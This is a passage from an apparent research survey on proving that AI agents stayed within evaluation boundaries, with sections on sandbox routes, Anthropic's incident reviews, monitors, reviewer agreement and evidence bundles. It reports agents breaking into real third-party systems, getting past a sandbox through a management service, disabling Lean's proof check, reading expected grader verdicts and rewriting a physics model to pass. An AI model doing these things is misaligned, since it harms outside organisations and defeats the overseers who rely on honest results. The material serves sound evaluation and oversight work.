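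3. Nobody knows every route.
4. So a clean log shows at most that the agent made no crossing on the routes that the evaluator watched.

The conclusion is sound, but how serious a problem it is depends on the evaluation. The demand to watch every route is slightly too strong, because an evaluator doesn't need to watch a route that tests have confirmed is closed. An unknown route is also much less likely in a simulator that offers the agent five functions, each of which finishes before it returns, than in a container with a command line and a network connection.

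A clean log is still evidence. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of a crossing at $p$, and the log would miss a crossing with probability $m$ but never invent one. After a clean log, the chance of a crossing is

$$P(\text{crossing} \mid \text{clean log}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and the log misses one crossing in ten, a log that shows no crossing lowers the chance that one happened to 1.1%. If the log misses half of them, the chance falls only to 5.3%, and if it covers only the wrong routes, the chance stays at 10%. An evaluator can estimate $m$ by staging crossings and counting how many appear in the log, but can only stage them on routes that somebody has thought of.

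### Complete mediation

In security engineering, complete mediation is the requirement that every access pass through a component that checks it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its principles for designing secure systems. In an agent evaluation, it would mean that the agent can't read a file, open a connection or change a setting without going through the monitor. If that holds and the monitor works, a log with no recorded crossing implies that none occurred. The evaluator then has to show that there is no way around the monitor.

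Showing that an agent did not leave its sandbox is easier when there are fewer routes out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the interface through which the harness calls the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. The guidance also asks them to have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, which can reveal routes that nobody has listed.

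Even a single connection can carry more than the evaluator intended. Some providers run web searches on their own servers at a model's request, so an agent could receive a published answer without the sandbox contacting a website. A sealed sandbox can also have an unknown flaw, as OpenAI discovered in July when its agents got out through a previously unreported vulnerability.

BenchShield doesn't achieve complete mediation of the agent's own actions, because it reconstructs them from the text of the tool calls. When it marks part of a command as opaque, the evaluator knows that something is missing. A raw network connection may leave no such mark, in which case the log looks the same as that of an agent that never connected. Refusing to pass unclear evidence therefore protects only against gaps that the software detects.

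### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

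The affected runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret string. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environments. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

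| Model | Affected runs | What the model did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | 24 July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 24 July |
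| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. They had been online from the start. A monitor that looked only for sandbox escapes would have correctly found none. A route can go unwatched without any clever exploit because an evaluator who believes that a connection is closed has little reason to monitor it.

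The earliest of the six runs dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The evidence was in the logs, since the reviewers found all three incidents within a day of starting. Anthropic later explained that it had generally run automated reviews only after runs had finished, and only on a sample of evaluation transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the activity.

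The figure of 1 in 23,500 counts only the break-ins that the review found, so it is not a rate of boundary violations. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company. Loading an outside web page would also have breached a rule against internet access, but Anthropic's July report gives no count of runs in which Claude did only that.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which dated from January. According to Anthropic, its July scan relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent did the searching, and this missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and only then scanned them. The fourth incident therefore appears to lie outside the 141,006 runs, and including it in the count would mean adding the missed runs to the denominator too, so the updated figure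 would not be seven in 141,006. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes the incident as undetected despite the earlier company-wide review, which could suggest, contrary to Anthropic's account, that a reviewer had read the run and overlooked the attack.

A false belief about which environments were online had caused the incidents. The July review partly repeated this mistake, because it covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online.

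Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search supports a negative claim much better because it looked for signs of access in the transcripts instead of relying on beliefs about the environments. The claim still covers only incidents of a certain severity. Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, though a weak one if the search's designers had those cases in mind. Planted examples that the designers hadn't seen would test the search better. The first stage could also miss an agent that got around its restrictions through a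 service on its own machine, since that might leave no public address in the transcript.

A complete transcript is of little use if the reviewer doesn't recognise a boundary crossing. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In *Terminal Wrench*, by contrast, removing the agents' commentary made hacks harder to detect. It seems wise to review a run both with and without the agent's reasoning, since that reasoning can help a reviewer when it is candid but mislead one when it is self-serving.

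Careful evaluators word their negative claims to reflect such limits. In an August security update, METR (2026) described an initial scan of its own evaluations and wrote that it "currently" had "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties. This is weaker than saying that no agent did so. To judge how much weaker, a reader would need to know which runs the scan covered and what kinds of attack it could have detected.

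### A service that no task file listed

The agent in the Civilization VI run got past its restrictions through the sandbox provider's management service. It first tried to open the directory of reference solutions, but the sandbox blocked the attempt. After finding the service, the agent tested it with a throwaway file, wrote its answer to the protected output directory, and read the answer back to check that it had arrived.

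The restrictions applied to the agent's user account, whereas the management service acted with its own authority. BenchShield's inspection of the task package found that the agent might be able to influence the output directory, but it could not find the route because no task file mentioned the service. Zheng and colleagues point out that every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has the same weakness.

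They conclude that only a system that observes the run can catch a route like this one. That seems right, but BenchShield, which does observe the run, could still miss it. Its check for forbidden network addresses excludes those that refer to the agent's own machine, and the management service was at such an address. The network rule as Zheng and colleagues describe it would therefore not have applied, although the command would still be in the record, where an auditor might notice it.

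Excluding local addresses is usually sensible, because agents often start small servers on their own machine to test their work. The exclusion is dangerous only if a privileged service is also listening there. Before the agent starts, an evaluator could list every service that responds from inside the container, then close or monitor any that the task doesn't need. This would have revealed the management service, but it would miss a service that started later in the run.

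### Effects that outlast the run

To claim that an agent never crossed the boundary during a run, an evaluator also has to decide when the run ends. The program in the robot task changed the physics model only when the tests ran it, after the agent had finished. Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online for about an hour, and every installation in that time resulted from a single upload.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) separates two conditions that evaluators often treat as one. Outcome finality means that no later event can change the result. Cross-unit separation means that one run can't change the relevant conditions of another. Waiting for a slow operation to finish can make the result final but leave the data it changed in place for the next agent. Isolating the runs protects the next agent, but the first result may still not be final.

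A test of finality replayed fixed tool calls, with no model involved, against a small local service. Each replay asked the service to save a value, which it did after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each delay. Scoring at the moment the agent stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, because all 150 delayed writes were still pending and counted as failures. Waiting for the writes to finish gave 200 out of 200 for the same actions.

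They then tested pairs of runs in which the first requested a write and the second started with a fresh task but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's delayed write replaced the value that the second run's score depended on. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the harness waited for the write to finish and then restored and checked the starting value. The harness has to wait first because a pending write can undo a reset.

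Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays and the shared storage into the experiment, so the results show how these errors arise but not how common they are. Starting each run in a fresh environment would have prevented none of the exploits in Zheng and colleagues' collection, although this may only mean that those benchmarks already do so. AISI's case was different because its agents left their materials on a public website, which resetting the sandbox would not have cleared.

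Interference can also make a clean log misleading. Suppose one agent in the telecom record-matching task downloads the labels into a cache that later runs share. A later agent could find them in what looks like an ordinary local file, and its log would contain no forbidden download. An attestation for the later run therefore needs evidence of the run's starting state as well as a record of the agent's actions.

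Published descriptions of benchmarks often lack this evidence. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks and evaluation frameworks. Eight clearly documented what they reset or deliberately kept between runs, but only three gave explicit evidence for counting the runs separately. Six didn't mention what happens to unfinished operations, two explained it in part, and the question didn't apply to the other two. The researchers chose the ten deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so the counts are only a rough guide to wider practice.

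Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping an open-effects record, with an entry for each operation or resource that might still matter after the agent stops. Each entry identifies the action that started the operation, the system responsible for it, its status when the run ended, the states it could still reach, and any way it could affect another run. The evaluator later uses the entry to check what happened. For a boundary attestation, the record would list any emails, uploads or background jobs still pending at the cut-off time. They warn that an empty record doesn't prove that nothing was pending, because the system that captures the entries may have missed some.

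### Claims that compare possible runs

An evaluator who watched every route and waited for every operation to finish might still be unable to tell from the log whether the agent's answer depended on hidden information. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) provides the theory that explains why.

A trace is the sequence of states that a system goes through in one execution, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. "The agent never opened the label file" is a trace property because a reader with a complete trace can check it without looking at any other run. If $S$ is the set of all traces that a system can produce and $P$ is the set of acceptable ones, the system satisfies the property when $S \subseteq P$.

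A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty $H$ when $S \in H$, so the test applies to all the possible traces together. Independence from hidden information is a condition of this kind:

$$\forall t, t' \in S:\quad \mathrm{pub}(t) = \mathrm{pub}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(t) = \mathrm{out}(t').$$

Here $\mathrm{pub}(t)$ is everything the agent is allowed to use, including any random numbers, and $\mathrm{out}(t)$ is its answer. If two runs differ only in the hidden labels, they must end with the same answer. Security researchers call conditions like this noninterference.

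Suppose the telecom data contains two billing records that clearly appear to belong to the same customer. The table shows what two agents would answer under two versions of the hidden labels.

| Agent | Answer if the labels say "same customer" | Answer if the labels say "different customers" |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the records | Same customer | Same customer |
| Copies the labels | Same customer | Different customers |

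In practice the labels have only one version, so the evaluator sees only the first column of answers, where the agents agree. Their answers would differ in a run with different labels, but that run never took place. A complete log of the copying run would show that the agent opened the labels, but not that its answers depended on them.

Researchers can sometimes carry out the missing run. Luo and Peng did this by planting correct and incorrect answers and comparing the results. Anthropic ran a related test on its internal research model, which had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped partly by luck. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, these experiments compare how often something happens under different conditions.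 They can show an agent's tendencies but not what caused its answer in the original run.

The practical alternative is to show that the hidden information never reached the agent. If nothing the agent received depended on the labels, changing them could not have changed its answer. A record of one run can support this claim if the monitoring is complete, without a comparison between possible runs. BenchShield's condition I1 follows this approach. It is stricter than independence requires, since it also rules out an agent that opens the labels and ignores them, but it is much easier to check.

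The evaluator has to consider more than the label file, because an agent that can submit repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed can gradually work out the labels without opening the file. Ten pass-or-fail replies can distinguish up to 1,024 possible answers. Error messages and test logs can reveal even more.

Tasks with several participants, such as negotiations, add a further difficulty because each side may have private information that the other should not learn. Unless the task's author specifies separate permissions for each role, BenchShield treats all the roles as one untrusted agent. Zheng and colleagues state that it does not check whether one role's private information influenced another.

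### Answers learned before the run

A record of what entered the run can't show what the model already knew. If the model's training data included the public repository for the telecom task, it might reproduce the correct clusters from memory. Even a complete and accurate log would then show no download, no access to a protected file and no unusual network traffic. Anthropic reports that in some of its training tasks the model could guess the answer from memory.

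Noninterference isn't a practical test here. To find out whether the answer depended on memorised labels, researchers would have to train a second model on data that differed only in those labels and compare the two models. For a large model, this would be far too expensive to justify for such a question.

A model is unlikely to have memorised labels that became public after its training data was collected, but it can be difficult to establish when they became public. Zheng and colleagues give 22 July 2026 as the release date of Terminal-Bench 3, but note that its developers had previously announced it under another name. The release date alone therefore doesn't show when the task files first appeared online.

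An evaluator can also alter the billing records so that the correct grouping changes, then run the agent again. If the agent returns the old grouping, that is strong evidence of memorisation. If it gets the new grouping right, it can evidently do the work, although it may still have relied on memory the first time. Keeping the labels private until the evaluation is over avoids much of the problem, but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

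## When permitted actions defeat the purpose of the task

An agent can open only permitted files, contact only permitted addresses and submit only the declared deliverable, yet still produce a result that doesn't show it has the skill the task was meant to measure. BenchShield's condition I7, semantic adequacy, covers this problem. A program can check the other six conditions against records, but deciding whether a submitted file is a solution or a trick requires interpreting its contents.

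Shao and colleagues constructed an example to test their audit. In it, a benchmark ran an algorithm once to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timer measured a lookup that took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results for reuse is standard programming practice, but here the score no longer measured the algorithm's speed.

### A proof, a grader and a robot controller

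In the Lean task, the agent had permission to submit a patch to the proof's source files. A pass was supposed to mean that Lean's kernel had checked the proof. The agent's patch used a debugging option to switch off that check, so the project rebuilt successfully with an invalid term in place of the proof. The submitted source is enough to establish this, because it contains both the option and the invalid term. Although the patch was a permitted handoff, the run failed structural checks I2 and I3 because the patch gave the agent control over a setting that belonged to the outcome procedure.

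Zheng and colleagues describe two other runs in which the agent's recorded actions contain no structural breach. In one, the agent had to extract maths problems and reference answers from PDF files, write a program to judge whether an answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference, run a small Qwen model on the problems, and report the model's answers and accuracy. It had to submit the extracted problems, the grading program and a results file.

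The agent's grading program memorised the visible practice tests. It also searched the memory of the program that called it for the expected verdict and returned that. The agent built the results file from the reference answers without running the model. Passing the tests therefore didn't show that the grading program could compare two answers, and the reported accuracy didn't measure anything.

The agent had written only to its own workspace, and the task required it to write those files. Looking up the expected verdict did expose protected information, but this happened when the tests loaded the grading program, after the agent had finished. The files' content and edit history, compared with the purpose stated in the task binding, decided the case.

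The robot task permitted the agent to submit a program that generates movements. The program also rewrote the physics model during scoring, so a pass didn't show that the movements would work on the robot as specified. The deciding evidence was again the code and its edit history, and the code's description of the function refers to a "checker-friendly near-massless model". The collection had no copy of the final program, so BenchShield's auditor worked from the edits recorded in the agent's stream of tool calls, which is the less trustworthy part of BenchShield's evidence.

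Better monitoring would have helped in the grader and robot cases. A recorder inside the scoring process could have caught the program reading the expected verdict or changing the model file. It would not have flagged the copied telecom clusters, because they are plain data.

### How the semantic audit works

The task binding states what the task is supposed to test and can list questions for review. In BenchShield, language models called auditors answer these questions without seeing each other's verdicts. For the grader and robot runs, the auditor received the deliverable, the edits that produced it and the intended purpose, but not the full transcript, the network records or the reward. Because the auditor doesn't know the reward, the reward can't influence its answer. It also hasn't read the agent's commentary, so it is harder to mislead with a plausible explanation, the way Mythos 5's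 reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

The restriction can also prevent an auditor from recognising copying. In the telecom task, an auditor with only the deliverable would see a plausible list of customers, and an auditor with only the network evidence would see a download. The sixth auditor has to connect the two to recognise the copying.

An auditor answers with a label and references to the supporting evidence. For the grader, the auditor labeled the deliverable as violating a requirement of the task and the agent as responsible, and cited particular edits. BenchShield stores the label with the auditor's configuration. If text hidden in a deliverable misled an auditor, the auditor might miss a violation of this kind, but its label couldn't erase a recorded breach.

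BenchShield treats the task as at fault by default, which protects honest agents. If the Lean project had come with the kernel check already switched off, an honest agent's final source would contain the same suspicious setting, but the edit history would show that the agent hadn't added it. As a second safeguard, an auditor's label counts against the agent only if a trusted component accepts it.

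This default leaves some cheating unattributed, because a run with a suspicious result but no clear evidence against the agent is labeled Inconclusive. That seems right for an accusation, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. BenchShield's test included three false accusations of honest agents, and the published results don't show whether an auditor's label caused them. Zheng and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for the auditors, and the grader and robot runs are illustrations rather than tests.

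An accepted label also changes the overall verdict to AgentViolation. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell whether the system recorded a forbidden action or a language model judged that a file defeated the purpose of the task.

### How well reviewers agree

If competent reviewers often disagree about the same run, a single reviewer's label is weak evidence. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, defines it as

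$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the proportion of cases on which two reviewers agree and $P_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Several papers from 2026 report kappa for related questions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public score but fails on hidden data, and had language models judge the runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) asked reviewers whether the agent's reasoning was deceptive in runs already confirmed as hacks. Dong and colleagues asked whether benchmarks had been right to fail computer-use agents, which requires a similar judgement about what a task demands, although it doesn't concern cheating.

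| Question | Source | Reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run involve reward hacking? | Prasad and colleagues | Two models | 0.87 |
| The same, on a task with no real pattern to learn | Prasad and colleagues | Two models | 0.52 |
| Was there a violation involving file reads? | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | A model and humans | 0.85 |
| Was there a violation in following instructions? | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | A model and humans | 0.37 |
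| Was the agent's reasoning deceptive? | *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | A model and one human | 0.70 |
| Was the failing verdict right? (150 runs) | Dong and colleagues | Two models | 0.71 |
| The same (104 harder runs) | Dong and colleagues | Two human groups | 0.59 |
| The same (104 harder runs) | Dong and colleagues | A human group and a model | 0.19 to 0.32 |

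Judges agree most when the evidence nearly settles the question, such as whether an agent read a file. They agree less on whether it followed its instructions, because that depends on what the instructions meant. The judges in *BAITBENCH* also had unusually good evidence, because they saw how each solution scored on hidden data, where the shortcut stops working. Few evaluators of ordinary benchmark runs have such scores.

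The judges had more trouble with the task that contained no pattern to learn, where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Agents in these runs often read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models. The agents' instructions forbade any use of the labels except through the official scoring program, but the judges' instructions counted reading them as reward hacking only if the leak affected the submitted solution. An agent could break the stated boundary and still correctly receive the label "not reward hacking", so even perfect agreement between the judges would not have shown whether the agents stayed within it.

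Two models can also agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. Dong and colleagues had human reviewers examine 104 runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. Counting those disagreements shows that the models agreed on about 89% of the 104 runs. The two human groups agreed on 85.6%, but neither group agreed with any model on more than 81.7%. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. The researchers chose some of these runs because the models disagreed on them, so the figures don't show how often reviewers agree on ordinary runs.

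Kappa can also be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2 runs out of 100, but not the same ones. They agree on 96 runs, but would be expected to agree on 96.08 by chance, so kappa is about −0.02. The raw agreement of 96% would be misleading too, since the reviewers never flagged the same run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports kappa values of −0.01 and −0.02 for its two rarest violations and attributes them to the rarity of the violations.

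A reader therefore also needs to know how often a reviewer wrongly flags honest agents. Shao and colleagues compared their HackDetect tool with human labels on 53 research runs. It caught 29 of 38 runs that had copied from the source paper and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 that had derived the answer. Its precision (the share of flagged runs that had copied) was 94%, but most runs in the sample had copied. If only 5% had, the same error rates would produce about four false flags for every correct one. Twelve honest runs are too few to estimate the error rate well, but the calculation is a good reason not to decide a case on one automatic label.

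Judgments of motive also differ. In the study of deceptive reasoning, GPT-5.5 labeled 35.4% of 491 hacks deceptive, while a human annotator labeled 24.0% of a random sample of 150 deceptive. BenchShield's auditors decide whether the agent caused the departure from the task's purpose, which is an easier question. An attestation doesn't need to include the agent's motive.

### Clever solutions and unclear tasks

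Reviewers who read the evidence perfectly would still sometimes disagree, because the task doesn't make clear what counts as solving it. Shao and colleagues describe a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any input in order. The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons, known to be optimal, and received full credit. HackDetect flagged the score as misleading because the record contained no independent search.

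That is a fair judgement if the task was supposed to measure discovery. If its author wanted the best network, the agent was right to use the known answer, as a sensible engineer would. The task referred to a publicly documented optimum, so I would blame the task before the agent.

Shao and colleagues also built a test in which a program had to work out which variables cause which others. The data listed causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The order came from the way the benchmark generated its data and was not evidence of causation, though someone might still praise an agent for noticing it.

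An unusual route can also be legitimate. Dong and colleagues found that automatic checks had rejected eight valid solutions to desktop tasks because the checks didn't cover the routes the agents took.

The best remedy is for the task's author to state its purpose before the run. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lets agents use public methods and search a saved copy of the web, but forbids them to download code or data. It accepts a task only if adapting the public work still leaves substantial engineering to do. These rules settle in advance whether using a published method counts as cheating, and make it less likely that such a method alone will earn a high score.

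A statement of purpose is often more useful than a list of forbidden tricks because it can rule out tricks nobody foresaw. If the binding requires a grading program that decides mathematical equivalence, a program that searches its caller's memory instead violates it, even if no rule mentions memory. But a broad statement leaves more to the reviewer's judgment, and a reviewer who asks only a narrow question, like the one about published telecom labels, may miss a different shortcut.

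Authors can sometimes replace the judgement with a better test. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software. An agent could make the system look healthy by emptying a queue or disabling traffic. The tests therefore keep sending traffic after the repair, restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that protected data is intact. These checks need no language model. Fu and colleagues did not grade whether the agent had correctly identified the fault, because pattern matching proved brittle and they considered a written rubric too subjective.

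Human reviewers can help settle the remaining cases, but they don't always agree either. In Dong and colleagues' study, two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, and one group judged the benchmark's verdict wrong in 20.2% of them, the other in 13.5%. Zheng and colleagues write that they report how much their annotators agreed before the team settled disagreements, but their paper gives no figure, so readers can't tell how many of the final labels were contested.

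Adjudicators who change a score should also keep the original. Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 runs in their main comparison and gave a score of zero where a model had intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the graded work. This changed eight scores but no model's rank. They published the original scores with the audit data, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can reverse it.

When review doesn't settle a question, the answer should be "unresolved". Dong and colleagues labeled 5 of their 150 runs "unclear" because the released evidence couldn't establish the right verdict. Prasad and colleagues allowed their judges to answer "unclear" only if the evidence was contradictory or critically incomplete. Neither definition fits the sorting network, where the evidence is complete but the task's purpose is in dispute. An attestation should distinguish missing evidence from a disputed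 purpose, because better logging can fix the former but only the task's author can clarify the purpose.

An attestation can include a reviewed judgement, with reasons, on questions of meaning. It should state the structural result separately, then list each question with its answer, the evidence, the reviewer and any dissent. For the robot run, the structural entry would report no breach in the agent's recorded actions. The entry on meaning would record an auditor's finding that the submitted program altered the physics model to pass the test, and would cite the function and the revision that fixed its file path. A reader who thinks the auditor was wrong could then reject that finding and still accept the structural result.

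## Records that others can recheck and reuse

To reject one finding and keep the rest, a reader needs the evidence behind each finding. That evidence belongs in an evidence bundle, the sealed set of records, versions and manifests that supports an attestation. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on defensive cybersecurity, requires its harness to let a reader observe and reproduce every action from the recorded run alone.

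### What the bundle has to contain

| Item | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Identity of the model and its settings | Someone credits the run to a model or configuration that didn't produce it |
| Versions of the task, the harness and the agent's software | A later reader checks the run against files that have since changed |
| Declared boundary, with its date | The evaluator draws the boundary after seeing the score |
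| Starting state, actions and network traffic | A download or an outside contact leaves no trace |
| Inputs to the outcome procedure | The tests load a file that the agent left behind |
| Origin of the reward | The harness reads a score that the agent wrote |
| Version of the checker | Nobody can tell which verdicts a bug affected |
| Known gaps | A reader takes missing evidence as evidence of good conduct |
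| Who issued the claim | A reader can't tell whether the issuer had an interest in the score |

A model that runs on a provider's servers is harder to identify than a file, because outsiders can't compute its hash. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) presents a system for assessing agents that change stored data, such as orders and refunds. The system keeps the model identifier that the provider returns with each reply, but Gao notes that even a matching identifier doesn't prove that the underlying model stayed the same. Settings matter too, including the limit on reply length. In an earlier set of runs, the program that played the customer produced 116 replies of exactly 2,048 tokens, which was the limit. Gao had not kept the reason each reply ended, so the records can't show whether the limit cut them off.

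The software between the model and the harness also needs a version number. Zheng and colleagues connected Claude Code to their harness through an adapter. They note that the same tool-call label can mean a shell command in one adapter and a file path in another, so BenchShield reads the arguments of each call. A checker that relied on the label could misclassify a download as an ordinary file operation.

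Hashes are a good way to record task versions. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of economic decisions on a limited budget, ties every reported run to hashes of its task files. In *EnvOS* (2026), Kadu, Gopal and colleagues test agents in software whose data changes while the agents work. Before a study begins, they record hashes of 29 paths in their code repository and of the relevant container images, along with the name of the requested model. Their software will not start a run if any of these has changed.

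It helps to keep evidence of the agent's actions from both ends of an exchange. *Claw-Eval* (2026) combines the agent's trace with logs of the requests that outside services received and a snapshot of the environment after the run. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also takes a snapshot before the run, which could reveal anything left over from an earlier one. Kadu and colleagues record separately that a website served a page and that the page reached the model. The second record helps show whether protected material stayed hidden from the agent, since a server log alone doesn't show what the model received.

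A finding should be traceable to its source. Shao and colleagues keep a pointer from each recorded tool call to the raw log, along with hashes of the submitted files and the grader's own message, so another reader can follow an accusation to the exact lines that support it.

BenchShield's bundle holds records of actions and lifecycle events, lists of resources and network contacts, the deliverables, the test inputs, the origin of the reward and the analysis of the task package. These cover most of the table. An outsider would also want the model's settings and the issuer's name, which Zheng and colleagues don't mention. They do mark gaps, such as the missing final program in the record of the robot run.

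### An illustrative record

The example record below is for the honest run of the telecom record-matching task. The task, boundary and score follow the published case. Everything else, including the model, dates, counts and issuer, is invented.

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY
Run         telecom-entity-resolution, attempt 2
Model       Example-1, provider's August 2026 version, default settings
Software    task package (hash 1), harness and adapter (hash 2)
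Boundary    binding version 1, fixed the day before the run (hash 3)
Start       fresh container, snapshot taken (hash 4)
Actions     214 tool calls (hash 5)
Network     host log (hash 6): a package index and two documentation
            sites; no contact with the task's repository
Handoff     customer_clusters.json (hash 7), the only agent file loaded
Reward      1.00, read from the test container's own reward file
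Gaps        file reads by programs the agent wrote; training data
Structural  no breach of I1 to I6 in the records
Exposure    published labels reachable over the network
Meaning     clusters inferred from the billing records; reviewer A,
            who did not see the reward, cites calls 31 to 188
Verdict     VectorExposed
Checker     version 1.3 (hash 8)
Issuer      Example Testing, paid by the benchmark's operator
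```

The verdict is VectorExposed because the agent could have accessed the labels, although the records contain no sign that it did. A reader who doubts the reviewer can examine calls 31 to 188. The claim is limited because a program written by the agent could have read a file without producing a separate entry, and the model might have seen the labels in training.

### Judging an old run again

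An evaluator can't recheck a past run by running the agent again, because that produces a different run. Replay avoids this by applying the checker to the stored records. If $B$ is the sealed bundle and $f_k$ is version $k$ of the checker, the verdict is

$$V = f_k(B).$$

The verdict depends only on the bundle and the checker, so anyone who has both gets the same answer. Replacing $f_k$ with a corrected version shows what the correction changes while the agent's behaviour stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues use the same code for live and archived runs, so both are always processed the same way.

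Checkers need correcting often enough that it is useful to keep records that can be rechecked. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own system during development, and in seven cases the faulty code had already scored an archived run. Gao found a fault in a second checker, written separately to test the first. It expected a tool reply for every action the agent chose, but the harness recorded refused actions without one. Fixing this changed whether six records were judged fit for assessment. Gao applied the corrected checker to all 32 records without running any agent again, and kept both versions of the checker.

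Applying each revision of the checker to every run and publishing the old results beside the new ones are precautions worth copying. They make it much harder for an evaluator to quietly revise the checker for selected runs until a favoured model passes.

For replay to work, the bundle must contain everything the checker consults. The binding for the telecom task forbids a published copy of the labels. If the checker consulted the public repository during each replay, moving a file there could change the verdict on an old run. The bundle therefore needs the forbidden files as they were on the day of the run, or hashes of them.

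Zheng and colleagues concede that BenchShield relies partly on a language model to interpret raw actions, and the model may give a different answer the second time. The bundle should keep the first answer so that a replay can reproduce the original verdict exactly. A reader who wants to test the interpretation can run the model again and compare the results.

Replaying a saved run can't show how an agent would have responded to an intervention. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much human review an agent needs before a company can rely on it. Saved runs are enough to compare rules for accepting finished work or passing it to a person, because that decision comes after the agent has stopped. They aren't enough when a reviewer steps in partway, since the agent would then have acted differently. Similarly, replaying the Civilization run could show when a monitor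 would have raised the alarm, but not what the agent would have tried next if the monitor had blocked it.

### Whether the verdict can be used today

A correct verdict on an old run can still be wrong to cite now. Gao separates what happened, what the evidence establishes about it, and whether the conclusion has enough support for current use. In the telecom task, whether the agent downloaded the labels is a fixed fact, but the surviving log may not be enough to establish it. If the maintainers later revise the task, a sound verdict on the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

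In one of Gao's experiments, a checker treated missing evidence as bad behaviour. The experiment used 192 finished runs in which agents handled product returns for a simulated shop, and 187 of the returns had succeeded. Gao copied the records and removed the fields needed to judge each return from the copies. The basic checker marked all 192 copies as failures, while a version that first tested whether the record was complete marked them all "unknown".

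For present use, Gao's system applies a rule with four conditions, each either true or false:

$$Q = I_{\text{binding}} \wedge I_{\text{integrity}} \wedge I_{\text{contract}} \wedge I_{\text{dependency}}.$$

- *Binding*: the evidence belongs to this run, this agent and this task specification.
- *Integrity*: the stored evidence is intact.
- *Contract*: the system supports the set of obligations against which it judged the run.
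- *Dependency*: the measuring software and its declared components are the ones named in the record.

If any of the four conditions fails, the system withholds the report but leaves the historical judgement unchanged. If a record meets all four but its outcome is "unknown", the system reports it as unknown. Changes that don't affect the measurement, such as a new page layout, don't count against the record.

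The contract matters because the same events can pass under one set of obligations and fail under another. In one of Gao's runs, an agent tried to close a support ticket in someone else's name. The simulated system refused the request, and the agent then closed the ticket correctly under its own name. Gao's contract concerned lasting effects, so the run passed. If the boundary had forbidden such requests, BenchShield's rule on attempts would have counted the refused request as a violation.

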